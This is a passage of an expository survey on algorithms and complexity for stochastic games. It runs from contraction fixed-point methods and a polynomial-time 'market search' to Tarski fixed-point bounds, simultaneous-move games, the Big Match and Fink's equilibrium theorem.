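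This works because one visit to colour 10 outweighs any number of visits to lower colours, so a single colour can stand for a whole stretch of play. In a mean-payoff game the rewards add up, so a million rewards of −1 outweigh one reward of 999,999. A record would have to store sums, which can take exponentially many values. Later work indicated that none of the quasipolynomial methods for parity games extends to mean payoffs. The known reductions didn't help because they only turn parity games into mean-payoff games.

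### Few queries, long calculations between them

Progress on the other games came from a more abstract problem. Let f be the Shapley operator after the values are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) treats such a map as a black box. The algorithm can query any point x with d coordinates to get f(x), and it must find a point that f moves by at most ε. For a game, d is the number of states, and each query takes as much computation as one round of value iteration.

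Value iteration uses only part of the information from each query. The fixed point is closer to f(x) than to x, so the algorithm can discard every point z for which moving from x in the direction of f(x) gets no closer to z. Weber (2026), in *Query-Efficient Fixpoints of ℓₚ-Contractions*, proved that any region has a centre for which the discarded part contains at least 1/(d+1) of the volume, whatever f(x) is. Each query at the centre therefore leaves at most a fraction d/(d+1) of the region. The algorithm does not discard points within roughly ε(1−γ) of the fixed point until it has an acceptable answer, and these points have a volume of about (ε(1−γ))ᵈ. About d² · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) queries are therefore enough. With 100 states and 1/(ε(1−γ)) = 2⁶⁰, that is about 420,000 queries, while value iteration could need more rounds than any computer can perform.

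Weber's theorem covers a family of distances, including the Euclidean one. For the maximum norm, Chen and two co-authors had already shown that a number of queries proportional to d · log(1/ε) suffices, but nobody knew how to find the centre quickly. Their first algorithm found it by brute force, which could take (1/ε)ᵈ steps for a single query. Chen and colleagues later noticed that the centre is the fixed point of a map that never increases the distance between two points, so an older fixed-point algorithm by Shellman and Sikorski can find it. That still takes exponential time, about (d · log(1/ε))^O(d).

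They also found a way to split the coordinates into two groups. An outer search looks for the coordinates in one group. For each of its queries, an inner search holds those coordinates fixed and finds a fixed point in the others, and the outer search then receives f's value at the combined point. These values must be consistent with a single well-behaved map, so the distance between any two inner solutions must not exceed the distance between their outer queries. In the maximum norm, each earlier solution therefore confines the new one to a box. Every two of these boxes overlap, which for boxes guarantees a point common to all of them, so a suitable solution exists.

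Feodorov and Haslebacher split the d coordinates into about √d groups of √d and nest the searches over the groups. Each group needs only polynomially many queries, and the slow calculation between queries involves √d coordinates instead of d. Nesting two searches multiplies their numbers of queries, so the total time is (d · log(1/ε))^O(√d). This gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games, as the earlier subexponential algorithms were all randomized.

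### Quasipolynomial time for every contraction

The bound fell again in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of manuscripts produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games. Lu and colleagues describe one dated October 5, which finds the states with value at least 0 in a mean-payoff game with chance, using 2^O((log L)²) bit operations. Subtracting t from every reward lets the same algorithm test whether a value is at least t, so binary search gives the values.

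These algorithms use the structure of the games, in particular that raising a guess never lowers the updated list. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), published in the same month, needs only the contraction property in the maximum norm, ℓ∞. Its algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, it moves one of the two opposite faces in every coordinate inwards by an eighth of the cube's side, so the side shrinks to 7/8 of its length. After 208 rounds, the side is below 2⁻⁴⁰ of its original length.

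Pushing a face is safe unless the fixed point lies within an eighth of the side from it. The algorithm therefore needs a label for each coordinate, "low" if the fixed point is near the lower face and "high" if it is near the upper one. In between, either label will do. It gets the labels in two steps:

- It solves two smaller fixed-point problems, each on at most half of the coordinates, with the others held at the centre of the box. It combines the two solutions into one point and queries f there. The answer gives correct labels, but only where the fixed point is extremely close to a face, at a distance proportional to 1−γ.
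- It shifts the faces of the box, asks for labels again, and combines the results by weighted votes. The scheme follows AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that turns many barely reliable classifiers into a reliable one by giving more weight to the examples they got wrong.

Shifting the faces by a tiny amount each time would take a number of calls proportional to 1/(1−γ), which is as slow as before. The voting scheme needs only log(1/(ε(1−γ)))^O(log d) calls. The dimension halves at each of about log d levels of recursion, and each level contributes such a factor, so the exponent of the total running time is on the order of log²d.

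### What one query reveals

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released another manuscript by an unreleased model, *Strongly polynomial linear programming*. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers had been able to solve linear programs in polynomial time since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the number of operations grew with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm removed this dependence. One-player games can be written as linear programs, so they now have a strongly polynomial algorithm for every discount factor, whereas Ye's algorithm is strongly polynomial only for a fixed discount factor.

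Two-player games aren't linear programs, but the manuscript also contains a search method, which Lu and colleagues adapted to find fixed points. It uses only whether f moves each coordinate of a query up or down.

Some of these directions can be wrong. In the two-state game with γ = 1/2, the values are 2.4 at A and 7.2 at B. For the guess (2.3, 5), the Shapley operator returns (2.15, 6.5). It moves A down although the true value is higher, because the guess for B is so low that gambling looks worthless. But it moves B, the state with the larger error, in the right direction. A coordinate with the largest error always moves in the right direction. If that error is E, every coordinate of the updated guess lies within γE of its true value, so a coordinate whose error was E must have moved towards its true value. Each query therefore gives the algorithm d directions, at least one of which is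 right, but doesn't identify which one.

### A market of guesses

The method is easiest to follow with a single coordinate. Suppose the fixed point is a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000. The algorithm gives each possible number a wealth, which starts at 1. Lu and colleagues call these candidates experts. The algorithm queries the weighted median, the number with at most half of the total wealth on either side. If f maps the median to a larger number, the algorithm multiplies the wealth of every number above the median by 17/16 and that of all others by 15/16. If f maps it to a smaller number, the algorithm multiplies the wealth of every number below the median by 17/16 and that of all others by 15/16.

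The total wealth never grows, because the favoured side holds at most half of it. Each query that misses the true number multiplies that number's wealth by 17/16. After 228 misses its wealth would exceed a million, the total at the start, so the algorithm must find the number before then. Bisection would need only 20 queries, but this version can be extended to many coordinates.

In d dimensions, a point is close enough to the fixed point v if it meets 2d requirements, two for each coordinate, which must be at least vᵢ − ε/2 and at most vᵢ + ε/2. A point's deficit on a requirement is the amount by which it violates that requirement. An expert now consists of a guessed threshold and four guessed requirements, each with a coordinate, a direction and a number. There is one expert for every combination of guesses, so some experts are entirely correct.

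An expert's utility at a point y is the largest deficit under its four guesses minus its threshold, or zero if that difference is negative. The algorithm proposes the y that minimizes the sum of all utilities, weighted by wealth. After receiving a direction for every coordinate, it updates the wealth of each expert with positive utility. It raises the wealth by 1/16 if the direction agrees with the guess that has the largest deficit, and lowers it by 1/16 otherwise. Ties count against the expert.

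The choice of y again keeps the total wealth from growing. Moving y slightly in the indicated directions would lower an expert's utility if the directions agree with its guess and raise it if they don't. Since y already minimises the weighted sum of utilities, this move can't lower that sum. The experts that gain wealth therefore hold at most as much as those that lose it.

### Searches within searches

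The wealth argument also needs correct experts to gain on average. They wouldn't if the algorithm queried y itself, because the directions might be right for just one of the 2d requirements. So the algorithm passes y to a subsidiary search, which returns another point x with smaller deficits, and uses the direction from y to x as the feedback. (In coordinates where x and y agree, it uses the direction in which f moves x.) If the subsidiary search has reduced every deficit to a threshold t′ or less, the feedback is right for all requirements whose deficit at y was at least t′.

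The proof gives each requirement a weight, with a total of 1. If more than a fifth of the weight lies on requirements whose deficits are above the current threshold, it chooses a higher threshold t′ such that the feedback is right for requirements with at least 3/16 of the weight. If an expert's four correct guesses are drawn at random according to the weights, at least one is in this group with probability at least 1 − (13/16)⁴, or about 0.56. The expert gains if so and at worst loses otherwise, so correct experts gain on average. Experts have four guesses because with only one they would usually miss the group. If at most a fifth of the weight lies above the threshold, the threshold stays the same and correct experts at least don't lose.

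The subsidiary search works the same way, with subsidiary searches of its own, down to a depth of about log(2d)/log(5/4) levels. The deepest searches make no queries and return the coordinate-wise median of the proposals made on the levels above them. The proof that this is good enough uses weights. At each level, it multiplies by four the weights of the fifth of the requirements with the largest deficits, then divides all weights by 1.6 so that they again add up to 1. If some requirement were still above the final threshold at most of the proposals, its weight would start at 1/(2d) and grow by a factor of at least 5/4 per level on average. At the bottom it would exceed 1, which is impossible. The weights are used only in the proof, and the algorithm never calculates them, because they depend on the hidden point.

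Every search above the bottom level repeats its step at least 524,289 times and returns the median of the points it has received. If this median violates a requirement by more than the search's threshold, then in most of the steps either the feedback was right for a large group or the subsidiary search failed. Correct experts gain on average in both cases. When a subsidiary search fails, they gain inside it and keep that gain, because each expert lends the search 1/16,384 of its wealth and gets back whatever that share has become. If the top-level search failed, some correct expert would have more wealth than the whole market. So the top-level search can't fail, and its result meets all 2d requirements.

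The number of top-level steps needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of experts. If 1−γ is 2^(−b) and the accuracy is 2^(−q), each guessed number is one of about 2^(b+q+6) whole numbers, and the number of experts grows with the fifth power of that count. Each additional binary digit of 1/(1−γ) or of the accuracy therefore adds 5 × 3,072 = 15,360 top-level steps, whereas in value iteration an additional digit of 1/(1−γ) doubles the bound on the number of rounds.

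The table of experts is exponentially long, so the algorithm can't store it in full. It groups experts that guess the same coordinates and directions and so differ in at most five whole numbers. The proposals made so far divide the range of each number into intervals, and experts whose numbers fall in the same intervals have had the same gains and losses. The algorithm therefore stores one entry per combination of intervals and uses formulas for sums of powers to count the experts in it. With these counts, it can minimise the weighted utility by convex optimisation. The coordinates of the proposals are whole or half numbers of limited size, so they need few digits.

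The whole algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the number of queries grows with about the 60th power of d. For the two-state game, the search has seven levels above the bottom one and makes more than 10⁴⁰ queries, although value iteration provably identifies the optimal actions after 14 rounds. For a game with 100 states, it makes more than 10¹⁴³ queries, while such a game with two actions at each state has only about 10³⁰ pairs of pure stationary strategies. With two actions at each state, the search makes fewer queries than there are pairs only from around 650 states. Lu and colleagues chose constants that keep the proof short, and nobody has a practical version yet.

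| Method | Time to find a point that the map moves by at most ε |
|---|---|
| Value iteration | proportional to log(1/ε)/(1−γ) |
| Shellman and Sikorski, 2003 | (log(1/ε))ᵈ |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher, 2026 | (d · log(1/ε))^O(√d) |
| Soleymani and Farina, October 2026 | (log(1/ε))^O(log²d) |
| Market search, November 2026 | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |

### From an approximate point to exact strategies

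Getting from the market search to a solution of the game takes only a few steps. If all rewards lie between −M and M, dividing the values by M/(1−γ) puts them between −1 and 1. The rescaled Shapley operator is still a contraction with factor γ, and evaluating it takes one pass over all the actions.

The algorithm doesn't need exact arithmetic to search for the fixed point. It uses a grid fine enough that the operator moves the worst coordinate at least seven grid steps in the right direction. Rounding the query and the answer can shift the result by at most two steps, so the direction remains correct.

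As in value iteration, the approximation only has to be accurate enough to identify the optimal actions, and n linear equations then give the exact values. Let D again be the largest whole number needed to clear any action's equation of fractions. After rescaling, the number of binary digits the search needs is about

(n+2) · log D + n + log(M/(1−γ)).

Each term is at most polynomial in the input length. In the two-state game, where D = 4 and M/(1−γ) = 12, the sum is 14. The market search takes time polynomial in the number of states and the number of digits, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time even when γ is part of the input.

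The same procedure solves games without discounting, because a pair of strategies that is optimal for a γ close enough to 1 is also optimal for the long-run average. The general threshold that guarantees this is extremely close to 1. For a game with 100 states and fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most 1,000, 1/(1−γ) has about 200,600 binary digits, and the bound on the number of rounds of value iteration has about 60,000 decimal digits. For the market search, the threshold lengthens the input by only a polynomial amount. Once the algorithm has the strategies, linear equations give the average payoffs. Reachability is a special case of the average payoff, so this also solves simple stochastic games, and known reductions extend the result to parity games, with or without chance.

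Soleymani and Farina pointed out in October that a polynomial-time algorithm for contractions in the maximum norm would also solve all these games in polynomial time. On November 28, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, listed a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among that week's three main advances in linear programming. Zwick and Paterson were therefore right to conjecture in 1996 that mean-payoff games are in P, and to expect that a proof might need new techniques.

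### Strongly polynomial time when few states are random

The number of operations in this procedure still grows with the length of the numbers in the game, so it isn't strongly polynomial. Lu and colleagues remove this dependence for games with few random states. In their model, chance acts only at separate random states, where neither player moves. They solve a mean-payoff game with k random states exactly in N^O(2ᵏ) operations, where N is the number of states and actions plus 2. For any fixed k, this bound is a polynomial that doesn't depend on the rewards or the probabilities. With k = 0, the result covers all games without chance, including those on which Dantzig's rule takes exponentially many switches.

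For games without chance, the first step is to solve the discounted version with a form of strategy iteration that improves both players' strategies at once. The update also works when an action is a lottery, so the two-state game can illustrate one round. Suppose Max plays "stay" and Min plays "delay". "Stay" guarantees Max at least 2 at A and 7 at B, while "delay" holds Max to at most 8/3 at A and 8 at B. The largest gap between these bounds is 1, at B, and their midpoints are 7/3 at A and 15/2 at B.

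The algorithm now looks for a correction to the midpoint at each state, between −1/4 and 1/4, a quarter of the gap in either direction. The correction at a state must equal the best action's gain over the midpoint plus the correction at the next state, cut off at these limits. The corrections are 0 at A and −1/4 at B, and the best actions are "gamble" and "pay". Subtracting 1/4 from the corrected midpoint gives new lower bounds of 25/12 at A and 7 at B, and adding 1/4 gives new upper bounds of 31/12 at A and 15/2 at B. The lower bound has improved at A, so Max switches to "gamble", and the upper bound has improved at B, so Min switches to "pay". Both strategies are now optimal.

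In general the gap at least halves in every round, however close γ is to 1. The equations for the corrections contain no discount factor, because discounting affects only the gains. The map behind them therefore never increases the distance between two points, but it may not reduce it either, so plain iteration could be very slow. Lu and colleagues solve the equations with the market search instead. They first replace the gains with short whole numbers that give the same result in every comparison the calculation might need, so the amount of work doesn't depend on the number of digits in the original data.

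If the gap had to shrink from 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, halving it would still take many rounds. But in a game without chance, a play under two pure stationary strategies follows a path into a loop, so every payoff is a sum of at most n terms from a fixed list of mn(n+1) numbers. The possible gap sizes therefore fall into a limited number of narrow bands. For example, if the only rewards are 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ and we ignore discounting, a gap can be around 1 or around 10¹⁰⁰ but not around 10⁵⁰. The algorithm can spend only a polynomial number of rounds in each band, and it skips the empty stretches between them.

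The algorithm then eliminates random states one at a time by treating the value of each as an unknown. In the two-state game, the only random element is the lottery after "gamble", which leads to A or B with equal probability. Let q be its expected value, and suppose the game ended there with payoff q. "Gamble" would be worth q/2, and always staying is worth 2, so the choice at A depends on whether the true q is above 4. The algorithm checks this by solving the game without chance for q = 4. This gives 2 at A and 7 at B. Their average, 4.5, is more than 4, so the true q is also above 4 and Max should gamble.

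This test always works because raising the assumed value by 1 raises the values of the other states by at most 1, so after discounting, the average rises by less than 1. The average minus the assumed value therefore falls as the assumed value rises, and it is zero only at the true value. At B, the same kind of test with q = 8 gives an average of 6, so the true q is below 8 and Min should pay. With both choices settled, q solves a linear equation and equals 4.8, the average of 2.4 and 7.2.

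Each comparison in the solver for k−1 random states can thus require another full run of that solver. Adding a random state therefore roughly squares the number of operations. This doubles the exponent of N, which is why the bound contains 2ᵏ. The older methods for simple stochastic games with few random states scale much better with k, taking about 2^O(k) times a polynomial, but their operation counts also depend on the number of digits.

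### Why monotonicity is not enough

The Shapley operator is a contraction, and it is also monotone, meaning that raising the estimated values never lowers the result. Alfred Tarski proved that every monotone function on a grid of whole numbers has a fixed point, and parity games, mean-payoff games and simple stochastic games all reduce to finding such a point. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would have solved all three kinds of game in polynomial time, and many researchers looked for one.

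*Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that Tarski fixed points can take far more queries to find than fixed points of contractions, which need only polynomially many. On a grid with k coordinates and n values for each, its algorithm finds a Tarski fixed point with about 5ᵏ(log n)^(log k) queries. The exponent of log n has to grow with log k, even for randomised algorithms and even if the fixed point is unique. For 1,024 coordinates, the exponent needed is between 6 and 10.

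A lower bound on queries doesn't rule out an algorithm that reads the formula or circuit behind the function. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) closed most of this gap in November. Its reduction starts from the problem of finding the end of a very long line, given one circuit that computes the next point from the current one and another that assigns each point a score that rises along the line. If the scores have h binary digits, the line can have 2ʰ points. The reduction turns this into a Tarski problem of size M, where M is about 2^√h, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The time M^(log M) is then about 2ʰ. So if the end can't be reached much faster than by following the line, Tarski's problem takes quasipolynomial time. ChatGPT found the first version of the reduction, which was much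 more complicated.

Cryptography gives reason to believe that such lines have no shortcut. Tarski's problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if repeated squaring modulo a large composite number cannot be sped up substantially and a strong form of the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces a verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash function, is secure. The same conclusion follows from a different set of assumptions that combines functional encryption with injective one-way functions. In either case, any method for stochastic games that relied on monotonicity alone would face the same limit. The market search avoids this limit because it requires the operator to be a contraction and doesn't use monotonicity.

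## What is lost when the players move at the same time?

The search for contraction fixed points does not require the players to take turns, so it also applies to the games that Shapley defined in 1953, in which both players choose an action at every state without seeing the other's choice. In these games, pure strategies no longer suffice, and linear equations no longer give the exact values. If the payoff is a long-run average, Max may have no optimal strategy.

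### A matrix game at every state

Suppose Max picks a row i and Min picks a column j. Together the two choices determine the reward r(i, j) and the probability p(u|i, j) of each next state u. Under a guess w, each cell has the worth

r(i, j) + γ · Σ p(u|i, j) w(u),

and these worths form a matrix. The optimality equations now set v(s) equal to the value of the matrix game at s, where the worths come from v itself. This is the most that Max can guarantee in a single round if both players may randomise. By the argument given earlier, the Shapley operator is still a contraction with factor γ.

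Matching pennies shows why pure strategies can fail when the players move at the same time. In every round each player shows heads or tails, and Min pays Max 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. If Max tosses a fair coin each round, the expected payoff is 1/2 per round against any strategy, which gives a discounted total of 1 when γ = 1/2. A pure strategy guarantees Max only 0, even if it uses memory, because Min can work out Max's next choice from the strategy and the history and show the other side.

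For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), suppose a and d are both larger than b and c, as in matching pennies. Max then plays the first row with the probability that makes both columns equally good for Min, which is (d−c)/(a+d−b−c), and the value is

(ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

### A game with an irrational value

The following game has one state, and γ is 1/2.

| | Min plays first action | Min plays second action |
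|---|---|---|
| Max plays first action | Max gets 1, play continues | Max gets 0, play ends |
| Max plays second action | Max gets 0, play ends | Max gets 1, play ends |

Let v be the value. The top left cell is worth 1 + v/2, the bottom right cell 1, and the others 0. The formula gives v = (1 + v/2)/(2 + v/2), which simplifies to

v² + 3v − 2 = 0.

The positive solution is v = (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.5616. Each player's optimal strategy is to play the first action with probability 1 − v, or about 0.4384. Both v and 1 − v are irrational.

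Value iteration from 0 produces the rational numbers 1/2, 5/9, 23/41, 105/187 and so on, which converge to an irrational limit. In a turn-based game, we can find the optimal actions from a good enough approximation and then solve linear equations for the exact values. This method doesn't work here because the optimal probabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the equation for v is quadratic.

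An algorithm can still describe such a number exactly, using a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and an interval that contains just one of its roots (Oliu-Barton, 2018, *New algorithms for solving stochastic games*). Here the polynomial is z² + 3z − 2 and the interval runs from 0 to 1. The degree can grow quickly with the number of states. In general, it is at most the number of pure stationary strategies of the player who has fewer of them, which is 1,024 in a game with ten states and two actions per player at each.

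Irrational values arise only if both players influence the next state from the same state. Hansen and Nie's *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information* (2025) names two classes of simultaneous-move games that have rational optimal strategies. In single-controller games, only one player's actions affect the next state. In switching-controller games, the player who controls the next state can differ from state to state. In both classes, the payments may depend on both players' choices.

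### Comparing a value with a fraction

For turn-based games, the question "is the value at least t?" has short certificates for both answers. When the players move at the same time, the value can be irrational, which makes the question much harder. If the top left reward in the last example is 2 instead of 1, the value becomes (√41 − 5)/2. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two games the players enter, the expected payoff is (√17 + √41 − 8)/4, and comparing it with t means comparing √17 + √41 with 4t + 8.

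With many such games, the task becomes the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number. Nobody has shown that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to make the comparison, and it is not known whether the problem is in NP. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that solving Shapley's games exactly is at least as hard as this problem.

*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, November 2026) strengthened this for reachability and long-run average payoffs. It starts from PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a list of instructions ends in a positive number. Each instruction adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier numbers, starting from 0 and 1. Starting from 2, thirty successive squarings give a number with more than a billion binary digits. The square-root-sum problem reduces to PosSLP.

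Asadi and Chatterjee translate such a list into a game that ends in either a win or a loss for Max. They work with centred values, meaning the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Swapping the players' roles changes the sign of a centred value, and a coin toss averages two of them. The new ingredient is a state that multiplies two centred values x and y, up to a factor of 1/8. The following matrix game has this effect:

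| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/2 + (x − y)/4 | −1/2 + (x + y)/4 |
| Bottom | −1/2 − (x + y)/4 | 1/2 − (x − y)/4 |

Each cell is a lottery: in the top left one, for example, Max wins with probability 1/2, and otherwise play moves with equal probability to a state of centred value x or to one of centred value −y. In the formula for two-by-two games, ad − bc is xy/4 and the denominator is 2, so the value is xy/8. By repeating this multiplication, a game with a few dozen states can compute numbers with billions of digits. The hardness remains even if no transition is random, each player has only two actions per state and t is 1/2.

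Asadi and Chatterjee also prove an upper limit on the problem's difficulty. Checking for a "yes" answer and checking for a "no" answer each reduce in polynomial time to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Algorithms can answer that question with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time.

### A formula for the value

*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) shows how to turn the whole discounted game into a single matrix. If the players use the pure stationary strategies i and j, then by Cramer's rule the payoff from a given state is a ratio of determinants, N(i, j)/D(i, j), where D(i, j) is positive.

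When the players randomise at each state, the payoff is not the average of these ratios. It is the average of N divided by the average of D, because a determinant is linear in each row and the choices at a state affect only one row. So the payoff is at least z exactly when the average of N(i, j) − zD(i, j) is at least 0. Let z be the true value. Max's optimal stationary strategy then keeps this average at 0 or above against every reply, and Min's keeps it at 0 or below. The matrix with entries

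N(i, j) − z·D(i, j)

therefore has value 0 when z is the value of the state. It has value 0 for no other z, because raising z lowers every entry.

For the game with the irrational value, this matrix has rows (1 − z/2, −z) and (−z, 1 − z). Its value is 0 when (1 − z/2)(1 − z) = z², which again simplifies to z² + 3z − 2 = 0.

An algorithm can try a number z, compute the value of the matrix by linear programming, and move z up or down according to the sign of that value. The matrix has a row for each of Max's pure stationary strategies and a column for each of Min's, so it has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns if there are ten states and each player has two actions in each state. Oliu-Barton proves that the exact value, whether discounted or average, can be computed in time polynomial in the numbers of rows and columns, which grow exponentially with the number of states. An algorithm that Hansen,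 Koucký and three co-authors published in 2011 also runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of states n, but the exponent grows roughly like n to the power n², which is about 4.3 billion for four states.

### Approximating discounted values in polynomial time

Approximation avoids the square-root-sum obstacle, and the market search of November 2026 makes it efficient. The search requires a maximum-norm contraction that is quick to evaluate. Here each evaluation involves solving one matrix game per state, which linear programming does in polynomial time.

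If the operator moves a point by at most ε(1−γ), that point is within ε of the values. This extra accuracy requires about log(1/(1−γ)) more binary digits, which is at most polynomial in the input length. The values of Shapley's discounted games can therefore be approximated in polynomial time for every γ. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out in October that a polynomial algorithm for contractions would imply this. A general contraction algorithm can only be expected to approximate the fixed point because, as *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (2024) notes, the fixed point may be irrational.

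The approximate values also give near-optimal strategies. Each player uses them to solve the matrix game at every state, and the earlier bound for nearly optimal play limits the loss. Max and Min still have to randomise, but rounded probabilities suffice.

This result is theoretical, since the market search is far too slow to use. The practical methods for simultaneous moves are less reliable than strategy iteration is for turn-based games. Badger, Huang and Petrik show in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* that a promising method by Filar and Tolwinski can loop forever even in small games, although its original paper claimed to prove that it converges.

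### The Big Match

Simultaneous moves cause a different problem when the payoff is a long-run average. Gillette's 1957 game, the Big Match, has only one state where the players have choices. Each day in that state, Max waits or stops while Min plays left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Max gets 1 today, play continues | Max gets 0 today, play continues |
| Stop | Max gets 0 every day from now on | Max gets 1 every day from now on |

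Min can hold Max to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day. Waiting then earns 1/2 per day on average, and stopping leads to 0 or 1 forever with equal probability.

No stationary strategy guarantees Max more than 0. If Max stops with the same positive probability every day, Min can always play left, so Max eventually stops and gets 0 forever. If Max never stops, Min can always play right, and Max gets 0.

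With memory, Max can get close to 1/2 but can't guarantee it exactly. Suppose a strategy guaranteed 1/2. It must sometimes stop, because otherwise Min could defeat it by always playing right. Take the earliest day on which it can stop, and a sequence of Min's earlier moves after which it stops that day with probability q > 0. Min can play that sequence, play left on that day, and toss a fair coin every day after that. Max gets 0 with probability q and an expected 1/2 otherwise, so the expected payoff is (1 − q)/2, which is less than 1/2.

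In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that guarantees Max a payoff as close to 1/2 as Max likes. Max keeps a counter c that starts at a whole number K, rises by 1 whenever Min plays left, and falls by 1 whenever Min plays right. Each day, Max stops with probability 1/(c+1)². The guaranteed payoff is K/(2(K+1)), which is 0.495 for K = 99.

To see why, let g(c) = c/(2(c+1)) be the claimed guarantee at counter c. At c = 1, Max stops with probability 1/4. If Min plays right, Max gets 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise the counter drops to 0, where g is 0. If Min plays left, Max gets 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise the counter rises to 2, where g is 1/3. Max's expected value is 1/4 in both cases, which equals g(1), and the same calculation gives g(c) for every c above 1. At c = 0 Max stops for certain, so the counter never goes below 0. If Max never stops, Min's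 right moves therefore never outnumber the left moves by more than K, and the long-run average is at least 1/2.

The counter has no upper limit, so the strategy needs infinite memory. Every other strategy with a guarantee close to 1/2 also needs infinite memory, a result Asadi and Chatterjee cite from the same 1968 paper.

With discounting, the rescaled value of the Big Match is 1/2 for every γ, and Max's optimal strategy is to stop each day with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ). This probability is 1/101 for γ = 0.99 and tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, but the limiting strategy, never stopping, guarantees Max only 0. In turn-based games, by contrast, one pair of strategies is optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

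### Approximating long-run averages

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value for the long-run average, and that this value is the limit of the rescaled discounted values.

One could therefore approximate it by solving a discounted game with γ close to 1, but γ may have to be extremely close. For ten states with two actions per player, where all rewards and probabilities are 0, 1/2 or 1, Oliu-Barton's bound for an accuracy of about 0.001 is γ = 1 − 2⁻⁷⁹⁸⁷²⁰. For turn-based games of this size, the general threshold for Blackwell optimality is about 1 − 2⁻²⁶⁷. Oliu-Barton's bound is at worst somewhat too cautious, because in some games with n states and p actions per player, γ needs more than about p^(n/2) binary digits. With 40 states and two actions, that is about a million digits. Writing down γ can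 thus take exponential time, so the market search doesn't give a polynomial algorithm for averages.

Asadi and Chatterjee keep these numbers short by writing them as sums of a few signed powers of two. The number 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ takes more than a million digits in ordinary binary but only two short exponents in this form, and computers can add, multiply and compare such sums quickly. The certificate for an approximate value is a mixed strategy for each player, plus lower and upper bounds on the payoffs when the opponent replies as well as possible. To check the lower bounds for Max's strategy, an algorithm applies once the Shapley operator of the problem Min faces when that strategy is fixed. If this lowers none of the bounds, they are all valid, by the same argument that showed every overestimate lies above the values.

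The difficult part of the proof is showing that short bounds always exist. The true values can be fractions such as 1/3, which cannot be written as a finite sum of powers of two, and two different values can be too close for ordinary rounding to preserve the inequalities. Asadi and Chatterjee apply a convex function to the list of values, which lowers each one slightly and preserves the inequalities.

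Deciding whether an average value is clearly above or clearly below t is therefore in both NP and coNP. Whether it is in P is open, as it was for turn-based games for decades. The only lower bound Asadi and Chatterjee list for approximation is that it is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, which now have a polynomial-time algorithm.

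## Do pure equilibria exist when the players' interests are not exactly opposed?

When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, a game may have no equilibrium in pure stationary strategies, even if the players take turns and see everything. Pure optimal strategies can also fail to exist in zero-sum games where the players move at the same time, because each player may need to hide the next move.

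In a general-sum game, each action gives every player a separate reward, whoever takes it, and each player tries to maximise the discounted sum of their own rewards. A profile is a list of strategies, one for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium from state s if no player can gain from s by changing only their own strategy, and an equilibrium from every state if this holds wherever play starts. A profile can be an equilibrium from s merely because play from s never reaches a state where some player would gain by changing strategy.

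If the other players use stationary strategies, each player faces a Markov decision process. A stationary profile is therefore an equilibrium from every state exactly when each player uses only actions with the highest value to that player, where values are computed from the profile's payoffs.

### A stationary equilibrium always exists

In *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, Fink (1964) proved that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium from every state. The players may move simultaneously and have different discount factors. Fink had in mind firms that compete for a market period after period.

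The proof starts by fixing a stationary profile x and considering the most each player could get if all the others stuck to x. Each player then faces a one-player problem, so the Shapley operator is a contraction and the player's optimal value is unique. Let φ(x) be the set of stationary profiles in which every player uses only actions that are best according to these values. If x belongs to φ(x), every player is already replying optimally to the others, so x is an equilibrium.

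Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists. It applies to a map that assigns a set to each point of a closed, bounded and convex region. Each set must be non-empty, convex and inside the region. In addition, if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in the sets assigned to xₙ converge to y, then y must be in the set assigned to x. Here the region consists of all mixed stationary profiles, and the sets φ(x) are convex because any mixture of best actions is also a best reply. The pure profiles alone are finitely many separate points and don't form a convex region, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one of them is an equilibrium.

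Takahashi's *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964) updates the payoffs and the strategies in a single map. The theorem also covers games with infinitely many actions at a state, if the action sets are compact and the rewards and probabilities are continuous. The game has a positive probability of ending at every step, as in Shapley's model.

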